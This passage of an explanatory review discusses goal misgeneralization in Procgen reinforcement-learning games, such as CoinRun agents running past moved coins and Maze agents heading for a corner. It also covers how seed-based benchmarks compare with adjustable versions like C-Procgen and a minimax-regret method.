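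Such a small share probably works because levels with moved coins take up more than 2% of the agent's training time. An agent that misses the coin can stay at the right-hand wall until the limit of 1,000 timesteps, while an ordinary episode lasts about 100. If the agent did this on 40% of the altered levels, those attempts alone would take up about 7% of its training time.

Shah, Varma and colleagues got the same result in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) with a different learning algorithm and a network with memory. Their agents had almost 100 million training levels available. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents earned nearly the same reward whether the coin was visible or invisible, so they were probably hitting it by accident. The agents of Langosco and colleagues missed the coin slightly less often than a player who couldn't see it would have. Agents that trained with the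 coin placed anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect it wherever it was.

Agents hit the coin by accident often enough to make a poor agent look fairly good. Armstrong and colleagues tested four players on 50,000 levels with moved coins.

| Player | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple program that moves or jumps right at random | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
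| Agent using their method, no human help | 65.42% |
| Agent using their method, one choice by a person | 71.70% |

The standard agent beat the simple program by less than four percentage points, possibly because it avoided enemies and pits. In one level, the agent jumped endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

The paper's own method, which belongs to the company Aligned AI, first let the agent explore 50 levels with moved coins and no reward. It then produced two guesses at the intended reward, roughly "reach the end" and "get the coin". In the best result, a person picked the right guess by comparing two pictures, and the agent trained on it for another 100,000 timesteps. The agent had therefore practised under the test conditions, so its score is not zero-shot. It still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels, so the paper's claim to have solved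 the problem is too strong.

### Corners, colours and keys

Langosco and colleagues altered two other Procgen games. In *Maze*, they put the cheese in the upper right corner of every training level. When they later placed it at random, the agent still went to the corner. They also trained agents with the cheese anywhere in a region around the corner. Larger regions gave better results on fully random mazes, but the agents kept relying on the corner until the region was quite large.

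That is less encouraging than the CoinRun result of Shah and colleagues, in which a narrow range of coin positions was enough. This may be because a maze agent that heads for the corner still gets close to the cheese when the cheese is a few cells away from it, so the habit keeps being rewarded. In CoinRun, an agent that runs right can run past a coin placed only slightly before the end.

In another version of *Maze*, the agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line in a random place. In the test, the maze contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line instead, and the agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. It had learned to follow colour more than shape. But nothing in its training showed which of the two mattered, and a person with the same training might also have chosen the gem.

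The researchers also turned *Heist* into a game in which the agent earns reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key was useful. In the test levels, which had twice as many keys as chests, the agent often collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although it needed only half of them. Even during training, collecting keys was not a perfect substitute for the intended goal, only a useful step that happened more often than the reward.

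Langosco and colleagues devised a statistical test to tell goal misgeneralization from a failure of capability without relying on judgement. It compares two explanations of an agent's path, that the agent is heading for some destination or that it is reacting in a fixed way to whatever is in front of it. On simulated paths in an empty grid of 20 by 20 cells, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old position was purposeful, and 0.07 for a path that mostly wandered at random. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger games, so their conclusions about CoinRun and *Maze* rest on watching the agents.

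### A seed as a control

Langosco and colleagues had to change the games' code because a seed can't move the coin. A seed also can't change any other feature in isolation. Levels from two CoinRun seeds usually differ in length, platforms, enemies and background, so an agent's failure on one of them doesn't show which difference caused it.

Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) make this their main criticism of benchmarks that rely entirely on seeds in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Of the 55 environments they reviewed, 21 use seeds to generate levels. They argue that when an environment relies only on seeds, the only meaningful choice is how many levels to train on. They say measuring generalization along one particular factor is "impossible without significant effort", because someone has to label the generated levels or take the generator apart.

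If a game's factors are adjustable, a researcher can run three kinds of test. Suppose, as an invented example, that every training level of *Leaper* has either one to five lanes of slow cars, or a single lane with cars of any speed. A test with three lanes of slow cars stays inside the training range, as an ordinary Procgen test does. A test with five lanes of fast cars combines familiar values in a new way, which Kirk and colleagues call combinatorial interpolation. A test with eight lanes exceeds the training range, which they call extrapolation. They expect extrapolation tests to be the hardest, and see no reason for ordinary reinforcement learning methods to succeed at them. An agent that does well on the seed split could fail either the combinatorial or the extrapolation test.

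Kirk and colleagues slightly understate how much control Procgen offers. A researcher can train an agent with one visual theme and test it with all of them, or train it in easy mode and test it in hard mode. These controls are coarse, though, because changing the mode alters several features of a level at once. The modes also don't separate levels cleanly by difficulty. In *C-Procgen*, Tan, Wang and Wang (2023) show a level from one game's easy mode that looks harder than one from its hard mode.

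Researchers can also misdescribe what a seed changes. *Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer* (2024), a study that uses Procgen, describes the seed as changing a game's background and colours, but in many of the games it changes the layout too. *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (2023) calls Procgen's level generation "both uncontrollable and unobservable". One of its experiments therefore used mazes where the positions of moss and lava tiles depended on their distance from the goal. The researchers could then test agents on rare arrangements that still followed this pattern, and they could not have specified such arrangements in Procgen.

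### Versions with adjustable levels

Tan and colleagues built C-Procgen, which lets researchers change more than 200 settings across the sixteen games. These cover the rules, rewards, map size, and character's abilities. In *Ninja*, for example, a researcher can set the number of sections in a level, how well the character steers in mid-air, and how much of the level is visible. Several copies of a game can run at once with different settings, and a program can change a copy's settings between episodes, so a curriculum can make levels harder as the agent improves. Each timestep takes about 10% longer than in the original Procgen.

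C-Procgen makes controlled experiments possible, but Tan and colleagues acknowledge that it has no standard test and that its many settings could make results from different studies hard to compare. Procgen's fixed modes and recommended set of 500 levels are less flexible, but they give research groups a common test.

The US Army Research Lab's *Procgen OOD Benchmark* takes a narrower approach and keeps the original benchmark as an option. Researchers can withhold some of the player images, enemy images or backgrounds, or part of the range of platform difficulty, during training or testing. For a factor with a natural order, such as difficulty, they can withhold values from the top or the middle of the range. CoinRun supports this for all four factors, *BigFish* only for enemies and backgrounds, and *Chaser* and *Plunder* for none.

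In the repository's example, the agent trains on about half of the backgrounds and is tested on all of them. About half of the test levels would then have a familiar background, which would hide part of any drop in performance. Testing only on the withheld backgrounds would measure the effect of new backgrounds more directly.

None of the four options moves the goal, so this version would not have exposed the agents that ran past the coin. Its designers chose factors that they expected to matter, but no list of settings can replace looking for what the training levels hold fixed. Langosco and colleagues found the coin problem by noticing that the coin's position never varied and asking what wrong behavior would still be rewarded as a result.

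### What the original tests claimed

The moved-coin result doesn't contradict OpenAI's published results. In the Procgen paper's conclusion, Cobbe and colleagues recommend the benchmark for its variety "within level distributions". Langosco and colleagues also describe Procgen as a test of generalization within one distribution, and present their altered levels as a different test.

Using the same generator with the same odds for training and test levels suits that purpose, because it leaves familiarity with the training levels as the main explanation for a gap in scores. If the coin moved only in the test levels, a drop in score could come from memorized layouts, the new position, or both. Despite their criticism, Kirk and colleagues think that testing on seeds held back from training should be standard throughout reinforcement learning, even for agents that train on an otherwise unlimited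 set of levels.

Whether running right was a mistake is also debatable. The training reward was equally consistent with running right and going for the coin, and running right is arguably the simpler rule. Researchers thought the agent should go for the coin because they knew the aim of the game. This is a fair defence of the learning algorithm, but anyone who wants to use the agent elsewhere still needs to know which rule it learned, and a high score on new seeds doesn't show that.

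### Do the lessons carry over?

Cobbe and colleagues hoped Procgen would be more than a test within one distribution, and wrote that they expected "many insights" from it to apply in more complex settings. The evidence so far only partly supports that expectation.

Cobbe and colleagues' central finding, that varied training levels lead to general skills, holds up if the training levels vary in the feature that will change. Increasing the number of training levels from 100,000 to nearly 100 million didn't teach agents to look for the coin, but moving the coin in 2% of levels helped a great deal. Cobbe and colleagues measured variety by the number of levels, but adding levels doesn't vary the features that the generator keeps fixed.

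Kirk and colleagues list five forms of data augmentation that improved scores on CoinRun or Procgen, and report that some also helped in simulated movement tasks with distracting backgrounds. Those tasks change what the agent sees, so success on them is little evidence that a method will help when the rules or the goal change. Kirk and colleagues also doubt that any method can improve every kind of generalization, since a change that helps in one setting may do harm in another.

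New kinds of object are harder still. In *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained agents on easy CoinRun levels and then moved them to harder ones with new enemies. Their program learns a model that predicts what the game will do next. If adjusting a few numbers restores good predictions on the new levels, as it might after a change of background, the program keeps the rest of the model. Otherwise it adds variables to represent what is new. Yang and colleagues report that this adapted better than existing methods, in CoinRun and in other games, but the agent needs some practice on the new levels. In a zero-shot test, the agent would have to recognize an unfamiliar creature as deadly before seeing what it does.

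The hardest split of this kind holds out whole games. *Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer* uses 12 Procgen games for training and the other four for testing. It reports separate scores for the training levels, new levels of the training games, and the unseen games.

Researchers were still using the altered maze in 2025. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) rebuilds it with mazes of a fixed size. A setting called α gives the probability that the program places the cheese at random when it edits a level, and otherwise the cheese goes in the top left corner. The best route is easy to compute in such a maze, so the program can calculate the agent's *regret* on each level:

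*regret = best possible score − agent's score*

An agent that always goes to the corner has little regret on most levels but a lot on the few where the cheese is somewhere else. Ordinary training maximizes the average score, so those few levels count for little when α is small. *Minimax regret* means choosing the policy whose worst regret is smallest, so one rare level can matter as much as thousands of common ones. The generator must still be able to produce such levels, because if α is zero, no training level distinguishes the cheese from the corner.

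The most direct test of the hope would be to rank several methods on Procgen's ordinary split, then again with one factor withheld, and see whether the order changes. The US Army Research Lab version would allow this. Its designers say that methods that help within one distribution often fail to help beyond it, even after small changes. Their repository has no results to support this and lists the accompanying paper as still in progress.
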